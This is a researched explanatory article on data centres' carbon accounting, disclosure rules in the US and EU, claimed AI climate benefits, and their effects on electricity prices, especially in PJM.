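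Google's contracts remove 93% of its location-based emissions in North America but only 16% in Asia and the Pacific, a region that accounts for two thirds of its market-based total. Microsoft's emissions follow a similar regional pattern. For North America, it reports 6.3 million tonnes on a location basis and 1,232 tonnes on a market basis.

Critics sometimes say that companies use market-based figures to conceal emissions. In 2025 a researcher at the Kairos Fellowship, a campaign group, told Computer Weekly that Google had reported a 12% fall in data centre energy emissions "by only reporting market-based emissions". The complaint is fair for the headline figure, but Alphabet also publishes its location-based total.

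Amazon's total emissions were about 81 million tonnes in 2025, 16% more than in 2024, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon emissions rose 16% in 2025* (2026). Purchased electricity makes up about 5% of that total under market-based accounting. Under location-based accounting, the total would be about 99 million tonnes and electricity's share would be 22%.

In November 2026 Amazon promised to cut emissions per unit of electricity by 65% between 2019 and 2030. Clancy (2026) reported in *Behind Amazon's new carbon-intensity pledge* that the company did not disclose the 2019 value. An analyst at the NewClimate Institute, a research group, objected that the target does not require total emissions to fall. The objection is sound, because if Amazon's electricity use tripled over the period, the company could meet the target with emissions 5% higher than in 2019.

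### The dispute over hourly matching

Under the current rules, a company can match its electricity use with contracted clean generation over a whole year. Suppose a data centre uses 100 megawatt-hours every hour, or 2,400 a day, and its owner contracts with a solar farm that generates 300 an hour for eight hours a day. The daily totals are equal, so under annual matching the company has matched 100% of its use. Hour by hour, the solar farm covers only 800 of the 2,400, because the data centre also runs when the farm isn't generating. If gas plants supply the other 1,600, they emit about 640 tonnes of carbon dioxide a day that the company doesn't have to report in its market-based figure.

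In October 2025 the protocol's governing board proposed that large organisations match their electricity use each hour with power that could plausibly reach them. Smaller organisations could continue with annual matching, and existing long-term contracts would keep some protection. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) reports nearly 1,100 responses and low support for the hourly rule. According to Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul*, 22% of respondents strongly favoured it, and support among businesses was 12%.

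Companies, industry groups and consultants sent 62% of the responses, and many of them would have to do the extra work or report higher emissions, so these percentages don't measure expert opinion. But non-profit groups and academics were also split, with roughly equal numbers for and against.

Among large technology companies, Google's approach is closest to the proposal. It began using hourly certificates in its 2025 accounts, although few are available so far, according to Trellis' *Google’s AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals*. Apple, Amazon and Schneider Electric, a maker of electrical equipment, oppose the proposal. They argued in a letter that tougher rules would slow companies' investment in clean energy, according to *Apple, Amazon, Schneider Electric Warn GHG Protocol*. Amazon and Meta also helped found the Emissions First Partnership, which wants companies to count the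 emissions that their purchases avoid, wherever the power plants are.

Each company prefers rules that suit its own investments. Google has spent years preparing for hourly matching, while a company that has bought mainly the cheapest wind and solar power would look worse under the new rule. But the two sides also disagree about the rule's effects. Opponents expect that higher costs and more paperwork would lead many buyers to stop buying clean power. Supporters reply that annual matching pays mostly for plants that developers would have built anyway, and that an hourly rule would create demand for batteries and for plants that run at night.

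Modelling supports the second view for companies that stay in the market. In 2024, Princeton University researchers including Jesse Jenkins found that annual matching did little to cut emissions across a power system, while hourly matching cut them at a higher cost to the buyer. The modelling can't show how many buyers would leave the market.

Other critics would prefer to measure the effect on marginal plants, those that change their output when supply changes. A new solar farm avoids about a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour on a grid where those plants burn coal, but almost none on a grid that already wastes solar power at midday. Gavin McCormick of WattTime, a non-profit that supplies marginal emissions data, told Trellis that this approach would be cheap and have more impact. According to GHG Protocol's *Summary of ISB Meeting* (2026), the board declined in July 2025 to put routine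 marginal reporting to consultation and sent the work to a separate project.

The board has since moved towards a compromise. The minutes of its July 2026 meeting, GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026), record an informal poll in which a large majority supported developing two market-based measures. One would follow the stricter hourly and local approach, and the other would keep annual matching with few limits on location. The board has not decided whether companies would have to report both. If reporting both is optional, companies will presumably publicise the lower figure.

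The annual rules still apply in late 2026. Trellis' *GHG Protocol adjusts standards update timelines* reports that a draft of a unified standard is due in the second quarter of 2027 and the standard is meant to take effect in 2028. Hourly data may become public sooner. Wright (2026), in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs*, reports that the Science Based Targets initiative, which approves corporate climate targets, will make major energy users disclose how closely they match by the hour, but will not yet require them to achieve a match.

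### Chips, buildings and gas turbines

Making chips, servers, and the steel and concrete for data centres emits greenhouse gases. Alphabet reports 9 million tonnes for equipment and buildings in 2025, including a small amount from customers' use of its devices. Microsoft's figure rose 44% in a year to 9 million tonnes. The Heart of Tech's *Google’s Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two* puts Google's data centre construction alone at about 2.3 million tonnes.

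Supply-chain emissions are growing quickly and are now often said to make up most of a technology company's total, but electricity contracts and certificates make their share look much larger. For Alphabet, scope 3 is 85% of the total when electricity emissions are market-based, but only about 51% when they are location-based.

These figures are also less precise than the electricity figures. Only about 7% of Alphabet's estimate for equipment and buildings uses data from its suppliers. Alphabet bases the rest on models of the hardware, standard values and, in some cases, the amount spent, so a rise in prices could look like a rise in emissions. Companies also count all of a server's manufacturing emissions in the year they buy it, so a building boom raises the annual total sharply even though the machines will run for years.

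ESG Dive reports that Google's headline emissions total excludes certain purchases that the company considers peripheral, and is lowered by certificates bought to cover part of its suppliers' electricity. The Heart of Tech's figures imply that the headline scope 3 total is about 11.5 million tonnes, compared with 15.9 million in Alphabet's full accounts.

Grid averages don't include emissions from on-site gas turbines, and how those emissions are reported depends on who owns the turbines. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* reports that about 30% of planned US data centre capacity includes on-site generation, nearly three quarters of it from gas. If the data centre's operator owns the turbines, their emissions normally fall in scope 1, where renewable certificates can't reduce them. If another company owns the turbines and sells the power to the data centre, the emissions fall in scope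 2, and the rules for reporting them are unsettled.

One gigawatt of efficient gas generation running all year emits about 3.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than the 2.9 million tonnes that Alphabet reported for all its operations in 2025 on a market basis. Many on-site turbines are less efficient, and gas leaking from wells and pipelines would add to the emissions.

A company's demand can also keep fossil fuel plants running elsewhere on the grid. According to PRI's investor statement *Report or address data center climate goals at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a utility plans three gas turbines in Louisiana, where Meta is building a very large data centre, and Meta's demand has delayed the closure of a coal plant in Nebraska. Market-based accounts don't capture such effects. Meta's market-based total for 2024 was 1,358 tonnes, which a 500-megawatt coal plant at full output emits in less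 than three hours.

### Claims that AI will cut emissions

Technology companies often reply that AI will prevent more emissions than it causes. The most careful large estimate is from the IEA, which calculated in 2025 that widespread use of existing AI applications could cut emissions by about 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, or around 5% of the energy sector's total. It expected electricity use by data centres to cause about 300 million tonnes of emissions that year, or up to 500 million if AI grew faster.

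The potential saving of 1.4 billion tonnes is three to five times the data centres' forecast emissions. But it assumes that factories, power companies and drivers adopt the AI applications widely, and the IEA warned that nothing then under way would ensure this. If they achieved a fifth of the potential, the saving would be 280 million tonnes, slightly less than the data centres' emissions under the lower forecast. The comparison also leaves out emissions from making chips.

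Other estimates are higher. The economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues calculated in 2025 that AI could cut emissions from electricity, food and road transport by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035. Google has repeatedly cited a Boston Consulting Group claim that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10% by 2030.

In February 2026 the energy analyst Ketan Joshi traced the consultants' figure to a 2021 blog post that based it on experience with clients. He examined 154 claims about AI's climate benefits and found that 26% cited published academic research and 36% cited no evidence, though an uncited claim may still be true. Most of the claims concerned older kinds of machine learning, such as forecasting and control software, and he found no case in which a tool like Gemini or Copilot had produced a substantial, verifiable cut in emissions. Environmental groups commissioned the work,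 so they had a motive to want this result, but readers can check the citations.

The best-documented savings come from automatic control of equipment, where engineers can compare energy use with the system on and off. DeepMind reported in 2016 that machine learning had cut the energy used to cool Google's data centres by 40%. Its researchers later measured savings of about 9% and 13% in live experiments at two commercial sites. These are good results for building managers, but they apply only to cooling. Overhead, which includes cooling, now accounts for only about 8% of the electricity used by Google's data centres.

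In 2023 Google and American Airlines also tested AI forecasts on 70 flights, using them to avoid air in which exhaust would form contrails, the long clouds that trap heat. The flights produced 54% fewer contrails than comparable ones. They also burned about 2% more fuel, so the climate benefit depends on how much warming the avoided contrails would have caused.

Google estimated that five of its products, including thermostats and a tool for mapping rooftop solar potential, helped others avoid about 26 million tonnes of emissions in 2024. According to Axios, Google's 2026 report extended such estimates to nine initiatives. A homeowner who uses the solar map and then buys panels might have bought them anyway. The panel maker, the installer and the electricity company could also all claim the same avoided emissions.

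Google separately says that efficient hardware, better software and clean energy avoided more than 58 million tonnes of emissions from its own operations in 2025, according to PPC Land's *Google cuts operational emissions 2% as AI supply chain emissions rise 25%*. It says its footprint would otherwise have been five times larger. The gap between its location-based and market-based figures is only 12 million tonnes, so most of the 58 million probably comes from a comparison with less efficient machines doing the same work. But Google would never have done as much computing if it had needed several times the energy, so the baseline is unrealistic.

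### Working out the net effect

A valid estimate starts with a baseline, the emissions that would have occurred without the AI system. Suppose a navigation app suggests routes that would save 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide compared with the routes its drivers used before. If the drivers would have saved 30 of those tonnes with an ordinary map, the AI accounts for 70. Cheaper trips may then encourage people to drive more. If this rebound effect cancels a fifth of the saving, 56 tonnes remain. Subtracting 6 tonnes for running the system and making its chips leaves a net saving of 50, half the original figure.

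Analysts can measure some of these steps. A company could offer the system to randomly chosen drivers, compare their total fuel use over several months with other drivers', and publish the result whether or not it was favourable. Measuring total fuel use rather than fuel per trip would capture much of the rebound. For a system that saves electricity, the analyst should count the emissions avoided at the marginal power plants, which reduce output when demand falls, and use the same method for the electricity that the AI consumes.

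A global estimate of AI's climate benefit would also have to include the uses of AI that raise emissions, such as finding and extracting more oil and gas, and the extra consumption that cheaper goods would bring. Those effects are hard to predict, and none of the headline estimates fully subtracts them. Savings should also be credited to the systems that produce them. A control program that cuts a factory's gas use may need very little computing, so its success is weak evidence that a new gigawatt data center campus, built mostly to train and run language models, will prevent as many emissions as it causes.

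## What companies and governments disclose

Operators meter the electricity and water their data centres use because they pay for both, and the utilities keep the same readings. Many disputes about AI's footprint could end quickly if operators or utilities published these figures.

On 24 February 2026 Eric Masanet told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that data centre operators report too little and too late. The federal government collects standard data on power plants, buildings, factories and transport but has no such programme for data centres, according to a summary of his testimony by the Bren School, where he teaches. The information the largest companies publish varies by level of reporting.

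| Level | What companies publish |
| --- | --- |
| Prompt | Google: electricity, water and emissions for the median Gemini text prompt. OpenAI: electricity and water for an "average" ChatGPT query, with no method. |
| Site | Apple: electricity. Meta: electricity and water withdrawals. Google: water withdrawals and consumption. |
| Region | Google and Microsoft: emissions from electricity, by part of the world. |
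| Whole company | Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft: yearly emissions, with and without credit for clean power contracts. |

Google, Apple and Meta report figures for individual sites. Most other operators give only regional or company totals, and some give nothing. Even these three don't publish everything needed to calculate a site's WUE (litres of water per kilowatt-hour of computing). Google publishes each site's water use but not its electricity use, while Apple publishes electricity but not water. Meta publishes both, but its water figure is for withdrawals, which include water that the site later returns.

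Developers who release their models openly could report the emissions from training them, but few do. Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, added a field for carbon emissions in 2022. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) reports that the field is filled in for less than 0.2% of the library's more than two million entries, or at most a few thousand. This figure somewhat understates disclosure, because some developers give emissions in a research paper instead, and many entries are copies or compressed versions that needed no new training.

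Wang and colleagues tried to estimate the missing emissions figures for the 5,227 models with more than 5,000 downloads. They checked the emissions in several ways where developers had disclosed enough, and used patterns in those models to estimate missing details for others. For models with almost no information, they relied on rough assumptions. They estimated a total of about 60,000 tonnes of greenhouse gas, give or take 24,000. Google's electricity use alone caused 250 times as much in 2025, before credit for clean power, so better disclosure by open developers would reveal only a small part of the industry's emissions.

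### Nondisclosure agreements and late reports

Before a data centre is built, the usual obstacle to disclosure is a nondisclosure agreement. A developer asks local officials to sign one before telling them how much power and water the project needs, so they can't pass this on to residents. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, in *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026), says that landowners and public officials regularly have to sign such agreements and that contracts between data centres and utilities are often confidential. Masanet made a similar complaint to Congress. Before approving a project, communities often cannot work out what it will take from their grid or river. Neither source gives a count, so it is hard to say how common the practice is.

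Developers have an ordinary reason to keep their plans secret while they are buying land, since sellers would raise their prices if they knew a technology company was coming. That reason no longer applies once the developer owns the land, which is normally well before the data center needs water.

After a site opens, companies usually disclose its figures in an annual sustainability report, if they disclose them at all. Google published its 2025 figures in June 2026, so a data centre that opened in January 2025 first appeared in them about 17 months later. The delay matters more because the industry is changing quickly. Berkeley Lab estimates that US data centres will use 29% more electricity in 2026 than in 2025, and at that rate a year-old total understates current use by 22%. Newer sites also have different cooling and denser racks of servers, so last year's water and efficiency ratios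 may not fit them.

The laboratory's 2024 report estimated electricity use, water use and emissions. Its June 2026 update covers only electricity, so its latest national estimate for water is still the one in the 2024 report.

### Europe's confidential database

The European Union already requires the kind of reporting that Masanet wants, but it keeps the results for individual sites from the public. A 2023 law, the Energy Efficiency Directive, required member states to make data centre owners publish information about each site, including its energy and water use, except where the law protects trade secrets. The European Commission, the EU's executive, set the detailed rules in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), which requires every data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to send its figures to a European database each year. The public sees only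 national and EU totals. Article 5 of the regulation classes the figures for each site as confidential commercial information, which also shields them from freedom of information requests.

*How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) traced that confidentiality clause to the tech industry. The Commission circulated a first draft in December 2023. A few weeks later, Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, each proposed the same new article on confidentiality. The Commission added it almost word for word in March 2024.

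A Commission official told the reporters that confidentiality had always been part of the proposal. This is partly true. The draft, which DIGITALEUROPE (2024) quotes beside the group's amendments, already limited publication to totals, but it had no clause against information requests. The lobby group also wanted the Commission to erase each site's data within two years and to stop asking for the floor area of computer rooms, but the final rules contain neither change. Two of its members, Danfoss and Siemens, opposed its request to remove indicators.

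Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause might break EU transparency rules or the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public access to environmental information. Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam said that authorities should decide case by case what deserves protection. These are expert opinions, not court rulings, but even EUDCA, the data centre operators' trade body, says that the directive's duty to publish and the later duty of confidentiality are hard to reconcile, and that the outcome depends on each member state. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern*, written with another campaign group, reports that Microsoft, Google and Amazon have lobbied Germany to treat site data as business secrets, citing consistency with the EU rules.

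The Commission fears that operators would stop reporting if it published their figures, according to people close to it. But only 36% of eligible data centres, about 770, have reported so far, and the Commission considers only 80% of that data reliable. That leaves usable data for roughly three in ten eligible sites. Even fewer operators might report without confidentiality, but the promise of it has not persuaded most of them to do so.

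In May 2026, thirty-five members of the European Parliament asked the European Commission to delete the secrecy clause. Joyner and Schmidt (2026), in *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*, reported that the Commission intended to keep the clause largely intact. The Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/…* (2026), a draft from March, changed the clause only to allow public labels for individual data centres. The draft also dropped the figures on data traffic, a change DIGITALEUROPE had asked for two years earlier.

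The EU's data centre labels will work like those on refrigerators. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) describes the July version, which grades each site from A to G on PUE (total electricity divided by computing electricity) and WUE (water used per unit of computing electricity). The label also shows where the site gets its energy and whether it could supply waste heat to its neighbours. The Commission put forward the final rules on 21 September, and The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reported that the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, would have two months to examine them. The first labels are due by 15 August 2027.

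Both grades rate efficiency, so they give little information about a site's total use. A data centre that uses 0.1 litres of water per kilowatt-hour gets an A for water, but if it ran 500 megawatts of computing at full power all year, it would use 438 million litres. A 1-megawatt site that uses 1.1 litres per kilowatt-hour gets a G, but would use less than 10 million litres in a year at full power. The grades can help a customer choose between two cloud providers, but a town that relies on one river needs to know the total volume a site uses.

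### Virginia's groundwater study

Governments also withhold their own reports. Virginia's legislature ordered a study of groundwater in the east of the state, due in January 2026, but the state refused to release it for more than six months. Richard Stuart, the Republican state senator whose bill required the study, could not get a copy, and the state's environmental regulator turned down a records request from the Associated Press. The governor's office handed the study over in August, after the news agency asked for comment on a story about the refusal, according to the agency's report, *Virginia Study on Data Centers Calls for Tighter Water Regulations* (Insurance Journal, 2026).

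The study concluded that a data centre with evaporative cooling would be unlikely to have a reliable groundwater supply anywhere in the region. A county considering such a project in the spring of 2026 had no access to this finding.

A spokesman for Governor Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat who took office in January, blamed the delay on a backlog left by the previous administration. Critics asked whether the link with data centres explained it, but nobody has produced evidence that it did. The study's contents are not especially damaging to the industry. It attributes the expected decline in groundwater to population growth and industrial use, and does not attribute the concerns about the aquifer to data centres. It notes that most existing and planned data-centre capacity is in areas where public utilities draw mainly on rivers and lakes.

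The scientists found no comprehensive public figures for how much groundwater data centres withdraw, so they tested hypothetical withdrawals.

### The federal survey

On 25 March 2026 the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) launched three voluntary pilot surveys, covering Texas, Washington State, and Northern Virginia together with Washington, DC. The agency identified 196 companies with data centres in those places and planned to ask each about at least one site (EIA, 2026). A company with many sites could therefore take part by reporting on only one.

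The same day, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to the agency to ask for a mandatory annual survey with public results. Their letter (Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, 2026) cites a 1974 law that lets the agency demand data from businesses engaged in "major energy consumption". The senators wanted data centres' hourly, peak and annual electricity use, the prices they pay, and the cost of any grid upgrades and who pays for them. They also asked for separate figures for the electricity used by AI servers and by ordinary cloud computing.

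EIA (2026) replied on 9 April that the pilots had to be voluntary under the general approval it was using for them, and that they would show which questions produce good data. The topics included annual electricity use, on-site generation, the age and size of buildings, PUE, servers and cooling, though each company would get only some of the questions. The agency planned to develop a mandatory survey after a second round of pilots in at least three more states, due to finish by 30 September. Warren's office announced prematurely that the senators had "secured" mandatory reporting, when the agency had promised only a plan.

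The EIA formally proposed the survey on 27 November. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) summarises the notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette. Form EIA-872 would go to every data centre designed for at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment. The agency expects 1,400 filers, each spending about 8.7 hours a year on the form, at a cost of roughly $830. It will accept comments until 26 January 2027 and intends to run the survey later that year, covering 2026.

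The notice says the agency will provide data on energy consumption and "physical and operational characteristics", but it does not list the questions or say whether companies must answer. It also says the agency will publish only aggregate results, so the senators' request for public information would produce national and possibly regional statistics, but no figures for named buildings.

The expected 1,400 filers are far fewer than the 4,147 US data centres that Talukder and colleagues mapped for their study of water stress. Many of those are probably too small to qualify. A campus may also count as a single data centre, since the definition includes groups of buildings that share power and cooling, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. The report also says that an energy bill Congress passed on 1 December directs the agency to include computing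 sites in an existing survey, Form 861.

### Two bills in Congress

Two bills would go further than the survey. Eugene Vindman, a Democratic representative from Virginia, introduced the Data Center Oversight Act in late October 2026. *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water use* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the act would make the EIA collect and publish information on existing and proposed data centres. Operators would have to disclose who owns a site, how much energy and water it uses, which supply costs might be added to other customers' bills, and whether the owners had signed nondisclosure agreements with public officials. A company that failed to report, or misled the agency, could be fined up to $1 million a day.

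The other bill, from the Democrats Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán, would require operators of AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report the full range of their environmental impacts to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every year. Reporting was voluntary in a 2024 version, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The new version includes penalties for reports more than six months late, but doesn't set the amounts. Senator Ed Markey introduced a matching bill with four Democratic cosponsors.

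The Beyer and Barragán bill would make reports public except for "confidential commercial information". Residents would learn how much water a site uses if the EPA read those words narrowly, but almost nothing if it read them as the European Commission did. Vindman's bill looks stronger on this point, at least as his office describes it. Both bills will lapse in January 2027 unless this Congress passes them, although Democrats will then control the House and could reintroduce them.

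### The industry's reasons

The companies' case for secrecy is believable for rack counts and data traffic but much less convincing for a year's water use. DIGITALEUROPE argued that a competitor who knew the number of racks in a building could work out what hardware it contains and what services it runs, especially by combining several indicators. Apple, Google and Meta all publish some yearly figures by site, so they evidently judge that they can tolerate the competitive risk.

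The group also warned that electricity and traffic figures could show attackers which sites matter most. Planning documents and satellite images already reveal a good deal about the size of large data centres, but a public ranking of buildings by data traffic would still give an attacker new information. That is a good reason to withhold the traffic figures, but not the water figures.

Disclosure is difficult in colocation data centres, where a landlord supplies the building and tenants bring their own servers. The landlord may not know what the tenants' machines do, and contracts can prevent the tenants from saying. The EU rules allow landlords to collect the data from tenants anonymously. For the first two reporting periods, landlords that could not gather all the data for certain indicators had to estimate the share of computer room floor area their figures covered.

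Companies also fear that people will misread the figures. Peters (2026) made this objection to the labels in *EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities*, written for a technology trade association, and DIGITALEUROPE (2026) points out that water use, energy efficiency and heat reuse depend on one another. The concern is reasonable, since a dry-cooled site in a hot region may get a good grade for water and a poor one for electricity because its designers made a sensible choice. The remedy is to publish each site's climate and cooling system beside its grade. Withholding data doesn't prevent misleading figures, because outsiders make estimates anyway. Alex de Vries-Gao, whose 2023 figure of 3 watt-hours per ChatGPT request still circulates, told Schmidt and Joyner that "you typically have to bend over backward to come up with any numbers".

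The lobby group said one of its worries was that campaign groups, as well as competitors, might request the data. Campaign groups do not compete with cloud companies, so the likely harm to a company is criticism or opposition to its next project. Companies understandably want to avoid both, but that is different from protecting a trade secret.

As a compromise, Masanet suggested to Congress that data centre operators pool their data, as the world's cement makers do in a scheme called Getting the Numbers Right. That scheme publishes what analysts need without exposing any one company's secrets. A data centre version would greatly improve national estimates but, like the EIA's survey, would be little help to a town that wants to know about one data centre.

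### Which disputes the data would end

| Disclosure | Would settle | Would leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each site's yearly water use | Its share of the local supply | Whether the utility can cope on the hottest day |
| Each site's peak water use | How much capacity the utility needs | Who damaged a nearby well |
| Each site's electricity use and grid capacity | The national total, and how much reserved capacity sits idle | How many planned sites companies will build |
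| Electricity and idle time of AI servers | AI's share of data centre electricity | How many more chips companies will buy |
| Electricity per token, by model | The cost of a typical chat or agent task | AI's total use |
| Hourly electricity and clean power | How far a "100% renewable" claim holds hour by hour | Which carbon accounting rule is best |

The third row matters most for national forecasts. Berkeley Lab assumes that data centres use about half the grid capacity they request. *EU’s data centre expansion will fast-track profits and power*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of large companies, cites a finding that data centres in the Netherlands use only about a third. If American sites resembled Dutch ones, they would use a third less electricity than Berkeley Lab's assumption implies. Form EIA-872 could resolve this if it collects both requested capacity and actual use.

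A report on what data centres used in the previous year would not show which planned projects are real. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) describes an October 2026 filing by the Department of Energy about PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States. In it, the department saw value in continuously tracking whether each project opens, shrinks, is delayed or is cancelled. Such a record would expose the duplicate and abandoned requests that now inflate some forecasts.

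None of the American or European measures described here clearly requires companies to publish the electricity used per prompt or token, so the argument over chatbots' electricity use will continue to depend on what Google, OpenAI and their competitors choose to release.

Figures for single sites can settle local arguments about quantities. In Newton County, Georgia, published figures for Meta's share of the public water supply range from 2% to 10%, and a daily record from the utility would explain the difference. It would not show why the Morris family's well filled with sediment, and no disclosure law can now supply readings from before construction began.

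## Whether data centres raise electricity bills

A data centre lowers other customers' bills if it pays its utility more than it adds to the utility's costs, and raises them if it pays less. This test is more complicated in much of the United States, where utilities buy power in regional markets and a large new buyer can raise the price for everyone.

### Sharing the cost of the grid

State regulators decide how much most private utilities may collect from their customers. According to *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara, 2026), a Columbia University review partly funded by Google's charitable arm, regulators multiply the value of the utility's plants, lines and other equipment by an allowed rate of return, then add running costs such as fuel, maintenance and taxes. Much of the total stays the same however much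 electricity people use, so extra sales spread those fixed costs over more units of electricity.

Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 TWh a year, so it charges 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover them. A data centre then buys 2 TWh a year at the same rate as other customers, and the lines and equipment to serve it cost an extra $100 million a year. The utility now spreads $1.1 billion over 12 TWh, or about 9.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. A household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month saves about $8 a month.

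If the extra equipment costs $300 million a year instead, the charge rises to 10.8 cents and the household pays about $8 more. At $200 million, the household's bill doesn't change, because each new kilowatt-hour costs as much to serve as the old ones did.

Discounts and bad forecasts can also make a data centre raise bills it would otherwise have lowered. At a special rate of 4 cents, the data centre would pay only $80 million towards its $100 million of equipment, and other customers would cover the rest. If the utility spent $200 million a year on a site that used half as much electricity as forecast, everyone's charge would rise to 10.9 cents.

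Martin and Peskoe, in *How you subsidize Big Tech with your electricity bill*, argue that utilities offer technology companies discounts and use their monopolies to shift the cost to the public. Many of the contracts are confidential, so outsiders can rarely check whether this is happening. A data centre may pay for its own substation but not for the larger, more distant lines that it makes necessary. Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite an analysis that found customers in seven PJM states were paying $4.3 billion to connect data centres, through transmission projects that were approved or charged to customers in 2024.

 

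The same review also reports evidence of savings. One study it cites estimated that a typical 100-megawatt data centre paid about $3.4 million more in 2025 than it cost to serve. The review also gives an estimate that each gigawatt of data centres could cut household bills at PG&E, a Californian utility, by 1 to 2%, and extends this to a cut of more than 10% from the 10 gigawatts developers have proposed. The first gigawatt may well save 1 to 2%, because PG&E's grid runs at only 45% of its capacity, but the tenth is less likely to because the spare capacity would be running out.

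### Capacity prices in PJM

PJM runs the largest US grid, which serves 67 million people in an area that includes Virginia, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. Its customers pay both for electricity and for power plants to be available during future peaks in demand. PJM sets the price of that availability in a capacity auction.

In such an auction, data centres can pay for everything they use and still raise other people's bills. Suppose a region needs 100,000 megawatts of capacity at $50 per megawatt a day, or $5 million a day. Data centres then add 5,000 megawatts of demand, and because supply is tight, the price rises to $150. The data centres pay $750,000 a day for their share, but everyone else now pays $15 million a day instead of $5 million.

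PJM's capacity price rose from $29 per megawatt-day for 2024 to $329 for 2026. The latest auction, for the year from June 2028, reached a price cap of $325. According to BTW Media, PJM bought 138,318 megawatts at that price, which comes to $16.4 billion for the year, but was 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability requirement.

The *Market Monitor Report* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, attributes $6.3 billion of that cost to data centres, and $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the cost of the last four auctions. These estimates compare the actual charges with what they would have been without data centre demand.

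These totals overstate the extra cost to other customers. PJM points out that some utilities cover part of their needs with their own plants or private contracts. Data centres also pay some of the charges themselves. They account for about 21 gigawatts of the demand in the latest auction. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), written for New Jersey's utility regulator, gives forecasts of PJM's summer peak: 156 gigawatts in 2026 and 183 in 2030. The data centres' share would therefore be about an eighth, and they would pay roughly $2 billion of the $16.4 billion. Other customers would pay about $4 billion more than they would have without the data centres.

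That calculation assumes the data centres will open. In the December 2025 auction, about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centres came from sites not yet built, Utility Dive (2026) reported. If some never open, the remaining customers will have paid for capacity nobody needed.

People also misquote the monitor's figures. The $47 billion in the headline of the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Utility Load Forecasts of Unbuilt Data Centers Costing Customers $47 Billion* (2026) is the cost of all the capacity bought in three auctions. Forecast data centres accounted for $21.3 billion of it.

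The cost per unit of electricity is the most useful figure for bills. In the first half of 2026, wholesale power in PJM cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour, up from $76.16 a year earlier. Monitoring Analytics estimates that data centres added $11.11 of that through capacity charges. If a utility passed this on in full, a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $11 more per month.

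Even so, data centres' capacity costs account for at most 29% of the $38 rise. Energy prices account for about 61%, and most of that increase came in January and February, when energy averaged $155 and $82 per megawatt-hour, compared with $40 to $48 from March to June. Utility Dive notes that the monitor's estimate excludes any effect of data centres on energy and transmission prices. Their full effect is therefore probably larger than $11.

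### Studies of retail prices

Researchers at Berkeley Lab and the consultancy Brattle found that US states where electricity demand grew faster from 2019 to 2024 generally had smaller price rises. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) notes, however, that a recent Berkeley Lab study did not find this pattern in the PJM region. *Data centers make easy targets for rising energy bills*, from the conservative think tank AEI, uses the state comparison to defend data centres but acknowledges that the pattern might not last.

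Companies may build data centres where they expect cheap power, so a correlation between growth and low prices does not show that growth lowers prices. In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) used a 1947 federal highway plan to try to separate cause from effect. Fibre-optic cables tend to follow the interstate highways, and data centres tend to be built near the cables. They argue that, after adjusting for population and economic output, the old plan should affect today's electricity prices only through data centres. They could then compare states whose planned highways made them more or less likely to attract data centres.

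One study found that data centres lowered average residential electricity prices between 2015 and 2024. It reports a fall of 3.5% for each doubling of data centre capacity, but its coefficient of −0.035 implies about 2.4%. The coefficient applies to what is in effect the natural logarithm of capacity, which rises by only 0.69 when capacity doubles.

The study is stronger evidence that data centres did not raise average prices than that they lowered them. Its method relies on a highway plan that never changes, so it cannot compare a state with its own past. Simpler comparisons within states showed almost no effect, and a test of year-to-year changes showed none. Two of the three researchers work at the industry-funded EPRI, but they report these weaker results openly.

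In *Who Pays for Growth?*, Meeks, Pless and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion for an overlapping period. They linked the arrival of data centres from 2010 to 2024 to the prices and investments of individual utilities, and found that the new data centres raised residential prices by 2.1%. Average prices rose by 5.6% at investor-owned utilities. The effect was smaller where utilities made better use of their existing equipment, which is consistent with the fixed-cost argument.

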